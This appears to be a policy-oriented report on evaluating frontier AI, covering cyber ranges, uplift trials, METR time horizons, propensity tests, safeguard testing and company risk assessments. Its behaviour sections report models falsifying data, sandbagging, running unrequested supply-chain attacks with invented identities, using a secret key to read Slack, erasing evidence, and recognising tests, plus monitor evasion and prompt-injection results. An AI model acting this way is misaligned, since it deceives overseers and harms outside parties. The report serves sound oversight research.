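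A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can attack without hurting anyone. UK AISI's range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and an AI agent has to extract sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as taking 32 steps across several machines. The agent has to find its way around the network, steal credentials and move between machines. This is closer to a real attack than a list of separate puzzles, but a simulated company can be easier or harder to break into than a real one.

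An uplift trial is the only kind of test that directly measures whether AI helps people do hands-on work, but it is also the slowest and most demanding to run. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked by themselves in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. They attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

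### Whom to compare the model with

An official cannot judge a score of 67 per cent on DualChem without comparing it with working chemists' scores on the same questions. Evaluators call this comparison a human baseline.

SecureBio has a related test on human pathogens. To set a baseline, it gave expert biologists questions from their own specialities, and more than half of them scored below 31 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a score of 61 per cent for Beam. Matching questions to specialities makes the comparison stricter, because the model is measured against each expert in the field that expert knows best. SecureBio's contract with the European Commission includes establishing such baselines through studies that compare AI performance with that of experts.

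METR measures how long people take to complete tasks instead of how well they score. It used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR counts only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Where METR had no usable times for a task, it relied on an expert's estimate. Such tasks made up 29 per cent of the 228 in a later version of the suite, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

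A task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Witkin criticises METR for drawing its human times from a small and biased sample of its peers. No group is neutral, so the builder should choose people who fit the threat model. To find out whether AI could replace a company's own engineers, the builder should time those engineers, but outsiders are the better comparison for a hacker who has never seen the network.

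An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people by comparing them with a control group that works without it. This guards against blaming the model for things people could have found on the internet anyway, a mistake that is easy to make with question sets. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's computers, and in a survey at the end only four of the group's 76 members said they had occasionally used such tools for help with the study.

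### Bringing out the model's best

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computing power to get a model's best performance. If testers give up early, they may declare a model safe that a determined criminal could use to do harm. They therefore have to decide which tools the model gets, how many attempts it can make and how much computing power it can use.

On its range, UK AISI gave the agent a standard set of security-testing tools and five independent attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). No model can process that much text at once, so the software condensed earlier parts of the record as the agent worked. A model's failure with a hundredth of that budget is weak evidence that it would fail with the full budget, so test reports should always state the budget beside the score.

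The threat model should also guide the size of the token budget, because a foreign intelligence service could pay for 100 million tokens many times over, while a lone amateur might not be able to. In practice, the testers' own circumstances often decide the budget. Some testers told Axios that they share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although the evaluators' voluntary standard says that at least 20 are often necessary.

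Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology, so their results show what the models could do for a novice rather than what the public products would have allowed.

In an uplift trial, participants have to elicit the model's capabilities themselves, and they may do it badly. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training with language models before the researchers assigned the groups. Those with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but struggled to get help with a task that required the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend the right reagents, and the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If the threat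 model is about novices, the trial should measure the effect of their poor prompting too, but the result could change as people get better at using models or as models need less skilled prompting.

### Scoring the results

METR scored every task in its original suite automatically, because automatic scoring takes little effort and applies the same standard to every model. If a task had a range of scores, METR converted the result to a pass or a fail. For most tasks, the pass mark was the target the human testers had tried to reach. For the eight-hour research problems, it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A pass means the model did about as well as a skilled person.

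Automatic scoring alone limits a test to tasks that a computer can mark. METR has recently added tasks that need human judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An official who looked only at the automatically scored tasks would have missed this weakness, but tasks that need human judgement take up experts' time with every new model.

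Test designers also have to decide whether to give partial credit. UK AISI groups the 32 steps of its attack into nine milestones and records how many the agent reaches. This lets officials see models getting closer to a complete attack before any of them succeeds. It can also alarm people too early, since an agent that reaches eight milestones has still not stolen the data. But a skilled person could complete the last part by hand, so partial progress matters more when the threat model includes such a person working with the model.

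Hong and colleagues' trial shows how much the answer can depend on the scoring. Their main measure, chosen before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks of the sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). By this measure AI gave no advantage. But only nine people succeeded, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. The uncertainty range runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

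The AI group did better on other measures, with a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility that AI makes people less successful.

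The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. The most likely interpretation is that mid-2025 models helped novices a little but did not make them competent. Those models already outperformed experts on some biology question sets, which is a strong reason not to treat a high score on such a set as proof of uplift. The trial cannot show what today's much stronger models would do.

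### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR reduces hundreds of passes and failures to one number, the time horizon. The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks take people longer, and that every doubling of the length has the same effect. Let h be the length of task, in minutes of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time, and let t be the length of any other task. The chance of success on that task is

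p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The expression log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times one would have to double t to get h. If t equals h, the expression is zero and p is one half. For shorter tasks p rises towards 1, and for longer ones it falls towards 0. The number b sets how steeply p changes. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, then estimated h and b using logistic regression, a standard way to fit such a curve to yes-or-no results.

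Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, can serve as an example. On METR's original suite it had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to find b. Rearranging the formula gives

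ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

With p = 0.8, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386. With h = 289 and t = 27, the difference between the logarithms is about 3.42. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives b ≈ 0.41.

The same formula predicts how the model would do on an eight-hour task. With t = 480, the difference between the logarithms is about −0.73. Multiplying by b gives −0.30, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.30)), or about 0.43. This 2025 model would therefore have completed about 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks like METR's, although its time horizon was under five hours. An official should not assume that a model can't do tasks longer than its time horizon.

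The predictions depend on the shape of the curve, especially for very long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* discusses a different curve, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. The table applies both curves to a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Success on METR's curve (b ≈ 0.41) | Success with a constant risk of failure |
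|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

METR's curve fits this model better on short tasks, where the model's actual 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. But at 40 hours, longer than any task in the original suite, the two predictions differ by a factor of about 70. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can do a week's work needs tasks that take a week, because a curve fitted to shorter tasks cannot establish this.

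Nguyen and Fithian found another weakness when they reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon falls in this range. A small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot there, so officials should not read much into a difference between 15 and 27 minutes.

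Horizons have grown several times over since then. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In November METR published new measurements using much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

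Results from real work are lower than METR's horizons imply. A model with a horizon of a week should complete more than half of all tasks that take four to eight hours, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 35 per cent of its own research tasks of that length, and on 46 per cent of those that take two to four hours. This suggests that METR's horizon describes well-specified tasks and probably overstates how well agents do on messy ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and takes such data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. The comparison is not exact, however, because OpenAI estimated both the length of the tasks and the success of its agents, and its researchers gave the agents a different kind of work. OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly, from 13 per cent of the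 four-to-eight-hour tasks in March to 35 per cent in October.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold is the score at which the public body will treat the capability as dangerous. The body should choose it before anyone sees the results, because afterwards everyone involved will know which models would reach a given threshold.

Expert performance is the easiest threshold to explain, and a human baseline supplies it directly, but models can reach it too early for it to be useful. In 2025, all the frontier models tested in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* did significantly better than human experts on a set of questions about chemical weapons. An official could not use that threshold to decide which of those models needs attention. A regulator could instead wait until a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack. That result would be much harder to dispute, but it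 would leave little time to prepare.

A time horizon can give some warning. Suppose a regulator decides to act when models can do a month of skilled work, about 167 hours. If the best model has a horizon of 40 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the regulator has a little over seven months. This estimate holds only if the trend continues, and the regulator would still need a threat model to explain why a month of work is the dangerous amount.

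The number of participants in an uplift trial should depend on the threshold, meaning the smallest increase in a novice's success that would worry the public body. If the body worries only about AI that triples a novice's success, Hong and colleagues' trial is fairly reassuring, because its interval for a typical task ends at 2.62. If a 50% increase would worry the body, the trial is inconclusive, and only a larger one could settle the question. A builder who recruits participants before the threshold is set may spend months on a trial that cannot answer the official's question.

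Since question sets are quick and trials are slow, a public body can run the questions on every new model, set a low threshold, and pay for a trial only when a model does much better than any that earlier trials covered. It then uses the questions only to decide which models to examine more closely, and they can work well for that purpose.

### What tests cost and how long they last

Much of the cost of a hard test is skilled labour. In a study of when AI agents become more expensive than people, METR assumed that human work costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original time horizons would cost about $380,000, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. Running the models adds to the cost. In the same study, METR capped computing and other operating costs at $10,000 per run.

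Uplift trials need even more hours. If all 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had attended every session, they would have spent a total of almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. The trial finished in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

Hacking tests can be expensive to build because they may require software vulnerabilities that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious vulnerabilities of this kind. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about them on the market where hackers sell them, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One vulnerability can cost between $50,000 and $100,000, so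 a test with ten would cost up to $1 million for the vulnerabilities alone. Each would stop being useful for testing once the software's maker found and fixed it. One AI company dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet, which would mean testing it on other people's systems.

Developers can also shorten a test's useful life by training on it, even unintentionally. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95 per cent, the companies may be training on the test. Scale AI and Vals AI keep their questions secret for this reason, but even a secret test will become too easy as models improve.

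METR's chart shows how quickly a test can become too easy for new models. The longest tasks in the original suite took people 30 hours, and OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon had to double four times to reach the longest tasks, which would take 16 months at one doubling every four months. METR used the chart for 14 months, from March 2025 until it added the final point, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026, even though it had enlarged the suite in the meantime. The measurements became unreliable even earlier, because METR can find a model's limit only by using tasks the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest.

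To get the same head start on a model with a 40-hour horizon, a builder would need tasks that take a skilled person 640 hours, or almost four months of full-time work. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. At $150 an hour, four attempts at one such task would cost $384,000. By the time the first person finished, the horizon might have doubled again.

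## Testing behaviour, safeguards and company practice

In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An official could not tell from this score alone how dangerous the models are, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was defending the network. UK AISI said that a real attacker would also have to get into the network, overcome the developer's safeguards and monitoring, and avoid or outpace the defenders, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

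The score also doesn't show whether the models would attack a network without being asked. OpenAI plans for both the risk that a malicious person uses Astra to do harm and the risk that the model takes unauthorised action itself. The company's internal use of a model matters too, because its staff may give agents access to code and computers months before public release.

### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

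In a propensity test, the tester gives a model a legitimate goal and creates a situation where lying, cheating or exceeding its assignment could bring it closer to that goal. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research describes GPT-5 giving auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, and using tools after explicitly promising not to. GPT-5 also deliberately did badly, which evaluators call sandbagging, in tests where a good result would have led to the removal of capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

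The tester has to decide how forcefully to state the model's goal in its instructions. Apollo found that the goals in a model's instructions significantly influence how deceptively it behaves. Telling a model that only its goal matters may bring out misbehaviour that a tester would otherwise miss, but few customers write such instructions, so the resulting rate of misbehaviour is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

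The tester then runs the same situation many times, because a model can behave differently each time and serious misbehaviour may be rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's tests of a near-final version of Astra in six environments. In one, a simulated research project on AI model welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

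A hundred runs were plenty to catch Sol, but not Astra. If p is the chance of misbehaviour in one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If Astra showed the behaviour in 0.17 per cent of runs, a test of 100 runs would have had only about a 16 per cent chance of detecting it. A tester would need about 1,760 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

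After the runs, the tester reads the records of the model's actions and, if the developer allows it, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). The final answer may look honest even when the work behind it was not. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers also need to read the records to interpret capability scores. The institute has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators find the parts of a long record that need a closer look and check their interpretation against the original.

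Finally, the tester has to rule out confusion, since a false label could be a careless mistake, for example. Apollo ran the welfare task another 20,000 times with instructions that explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra produced no false labels. At the original rate, there would have been about 34. The explanation may have made Astra more careful, so this doesn't completely rule out carelessness. But when Apollo questioned the model afterwards, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction, which is harder to explain as a mistake.

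### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an unusually concrete threat model for its test of Astra, because something similar had happened in its own laboratory. In summer 2026, agents in a routine hacking evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI says the evaluation compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. The testers had left the internet on so that agents could download tools. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on.

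For the new test, UK AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation. Earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real system. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

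Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

UK AISI varied the instructions to test whether Astra understood that the internet was out of bounds, which those figures do not show. In earlier results that OpenAI published, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain most of the misbehaviour. The gap between this 12 per cent and the later 29.2 per cent is a reason to report the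 exact set-up with any propensity score.

Astra considered the limits of its assignment in its chain of thought in every run of a subset that UK AISI examined. It often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Neither of the older models ever asked for permission. Astra's behaviour could be read as a clumsy attempt to stay within the rules or as a search for an excuse. Either way, it matters to a regulator because customers rarely spell out everything an agent must not do.

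OpenAI's own test of the same tendency ranked the models in the opposite order. It measured whether a model would exceed its assignment when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and that Astra never did.

The company also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending, and used an automated monitor to grade the results. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one of these cases, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

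| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Going beyond the authorised target on a hard or impossible task | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Falsifying data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

UK AISI's result shows that a model can improve on several tests of behaviour and get worse on another. It does not prove that Astra is less safe, but an official who saw only the last three rows would conclude that Astra is much safer. One possible reason for the mixed results is that OpenAI built its scope test after the Hugging Face break-in, while it was also working to prevent another, so the test may resemble what the company had already tried to fix. Outside testers are valuable here because they can choose situations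 that the developer did not have in mind.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Researchers usually measure it by having another model search the chain of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, then counting the runs that contain them. Apollo found such signs in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 with the same amount of reasoning. At Astra's maximum reasoning setting, the share was 50.6 per cent.

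Replaying real work makes a test harder for a model to recognise. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 per cent of runs, though the rate in the original work was 0.76 per cent. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed another model the original and replayed versions and asked which was real. It picked the replayed version 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart.

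A suspicious thought does not always affect what a model does, so OpenAI separately counts cases where a model appears to act on the thought in a way that undermines the test. It calls this oversight gaming. The count depends on interpreting the chain of thought, and that interpretation can't prove that the thought caused the action.

Awareness weakens a clean result because the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Suppose, as the worst case, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

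rate when unaware = measured rate / (1 − a)

If a is 41.1 per cent, as Apollo found, Astra's rate of falsified labels would rise from 0.17 per cent to 0.29 per cent, which is still low. But if Astra recognised 99 per cent of the tests and usually left this out of its chain of thought, the rate would be 17 per cent. This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that awareness the model does not write down is the greater danger. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so counting suspicious remarks may miss much of this awareness.

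Apollo had three days to test Astra, with access to the chain of thought on two of them. It said that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a bad result less convincing. UK AISI sees this as the main limitation of its Astra test, because the model often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the 29.2 per cent result is less alarming. In earlier security incidents, however, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that is careless whenever it suspects a simulation can therefore do real damage when it is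 wrong.

Researchers differ on how much behavioural tests can still show. Dan Selsam of OpenAI, quoted by NPR, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that results often reveal little about behaviour outside the test. But he sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a goal beyond it. This is compatible with Selsam's warning, since future models may be better at recognising tests and may have different goals.

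Checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training, can help testers tell whether a model's behaviour has improved or whether it behaves well because it recognises the test. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to follow safety principles. The rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. But the models often also became more aware of being tested, and a tester with only the finished model can't tell how much of the improvement came from that awareness. With a series of checkpoints, the tester can see whether misbehaviour fell before awareness rose or at the same time, and whether suspicious remarks disappeared from the chain of thought late in training.

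Access to a model's internals could also reveal that it recognises a test when its chain of thought doesn't mention this. In principle, researchers can look for a pattern in the model's internal computations that appears when it recognises a test, suppress that pattern and run the test again. If misbehaviour then increases, the original clean result was misleading. However, suppressing the pattern may change other things about the model. Evaluators who can only send requests to the finished product can't use this method.

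### Testing safeguards

Most products combine several safeguards. Testers should examine each one separately as well as the whole product, since a strong filter can hide a model that refuses very little.

OpenAI tested Astra's own refusals with its production filters switched off. It used a fixed set of known attacks, half of them generated by an attacking model withheld from Astra's training. Resisting only the familiar attacks would have suggested that Astra had learned those attacks rather than how to resist attacks in general. Other attackers could read each answer and adjust their next attempt. OpenAI also checks how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a safeguard that blocks everything would get a perfect security score but be useless to customers.

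A high success rate against single attacks can be misleading when the attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to mislead it with malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting n in a row would be the single-attempt rate raised to the power n. Astra would then withstand 100 attempts about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for its predecessor, but would withstand 1,000 only about 12 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and developers can block them, but a regulator should still ask how many tries the attacker had in the test behind a quoted success rate.

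Another measure is how long experts need to defeat the safeguards. Computer Weekly reports in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* that UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, but that the time its experts needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. Officials can interpret hours of expert work more easily than a percentage, because they can compare the hours with the effort a particular attacker could make. But these measurements soon go out of date, because automation can greatly reduce the labour an attacker needs. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that works against even the best-defended systems.

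Persistence also matters for testers. In 2025 the American centre CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first considered them useless to an attacker. After more work, it showed that they could be exploited about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so the product would have passed a shorter test. Safeguard tests are unusually useful to developers, who can fix a weakness and have the testers try again, though each round shows only that those testers could no longer get through.

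Tests of safeguards built into a model that anyone can download need to include retraining the model, because users can do this on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them. UK AISI studied protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found in October 2026 that this was effective and did little damage to legitimate abilities, but that the protection might not survive further training.

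### Assessing a whole company

Tests of one model before its release cannot show what a developer's agents are doing inside the company. METR began to address this in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 by giving OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. Its Frontier Risk Report went further and assessed four companies as they were in February and March 2026.

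METR asked what the companies' internal agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and other safeguards. To judge the agents' abilities, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they used the agents. METR found that when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to escape its developer's control.

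METR gave little weight to staged tests of the kind Apollo runs when it assessed the agents' behaviour. It relied more on incidents drawn from public documents, the companies' private reports and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user wanted and by what the agent had done to avoid detection. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes one incident in which an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

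METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem with incidents from real work, but these incidents don't show how often agents misbehave. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a regulator shouldn't rank companies by the number they report.

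To assess the safeguards, METR collected details of each company's monitoring and drew on a three-week attack one of its researchers had made on Anthropic's system. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR believes they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to defeat the monitors in the same way.

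These findings explain the limits METR put on its warning about rogue deployments. It thought agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It also expected the danger to grow within months. METR's conclusion depends heavily on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning, and OpenAI has since reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Officials should therefore treat the conclusion as a description of early 2026. METR recommends repeating such assessments periodically instead of waiting for each new product.

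METR also saw unpublished material for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the summer 2025 pilot report, on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, METR received an unredacted copy, a draft of the company's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR has since reviewed the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its assessment of the risks from automated research. A review takes less effort than a new assessment, but the company chooses the questions and makes the argument. METR proposes in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that evaluators also examine whether training has merely suppressed the evidence of worse misalignment.

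In its latest assessment, METR used data from August to October 2026 to examine how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the result grim but unsurprising.

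Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow AI's acceleration of its own development, and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung* reports that AI does not yet do this research fully autonomously, though METR's experts warn that it soon might. A regulator with only the public version would know that METR was worried but could not check the evidence on how much time remained to act.

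## Getting the tests into government hands

The quickest and cheapest way for a public body to use an outside test is to read the published results. But officials then can't rerun the test or change its instructions, and they may not see the most important findings, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research. A public body that needs more than the published results has to acquire the test itself.

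A government can get tests from outside organisations in several ways. Under a service contract, it pays a supplier to build or run a test to its specification. Under a joint research agreement, a public body and a company each contribute staff and knowledge. A grant pays a builder in advance, while a bounty pays for a finished test that meets published criteria, so the builder bears the risk of failure. A government can also use free software, but it needs staff who can run it.

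| Route | Who owns the test | Who can see it | Who runs it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | Buyer or supplier, depending on the contract | Buyer, supplier and any subcontractors | Either | A month to half a year before work starts |
| Joint research agreement | Whichever partner the agreement names | The partners, who can keep the questions secret | Either partner | 20 months to the first American test |
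| Grant or bounty | Usually the builder, unless the terms transfer it | Builder and funder, and often the public | The public body, once it has a working copy | Weeks to set up a fund, then the time to build |
| Free software | Its author, under a licence that lets others use and change it | Everyone, including AI developers | Anyone with the staff and access to a model | The same day |
| Published results | The evaluator | Readers see the results and part of the method | The evaluator | As soon as the evaluator publishes |

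### The European tender

The AI Office uses service contracts. Its main purchase is through tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, which the Commission funds from its Digital Europe Programme. The advance notice of spring 2025 put the value at €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A copy of the Commission's July 2025 call on a tender website gives €9.33 million.

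The tender has six lots, which suppliers could win separately. Five of them each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, including social disruption and the erosion of democratic processes (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets out similar work for each of these five lots, though the amount varies. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and the thresholds at which a result should cause concern. It then develops new tests that are private to the Commission and adds existing public tests to the same framework. It also writes a reference procedure and a reporting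 template so that officials can compare assessments by different people.

The remaining work continues as models change. The AI Office can order red teaming or uplift studies as needed, and the contractor regularly briefs it on new models, ways of eliciting dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents.

The sixth lot covers an interface for testing agents, along with cloud infrastructure and a method for running different kinds of tests. Testing an agent requires a simulated computer, tools for the agent to use and software that records what it does. If each of the other contractors built its own system, the AI Office's small staff would have to learn five systems. With a shared system, they could also run a hacking test and a loss-of-control test on the same model with the same settings.

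FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the first lot, which covers weapons. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names three subcontractors: GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and EquiStamp for engineering. The work will last three years.

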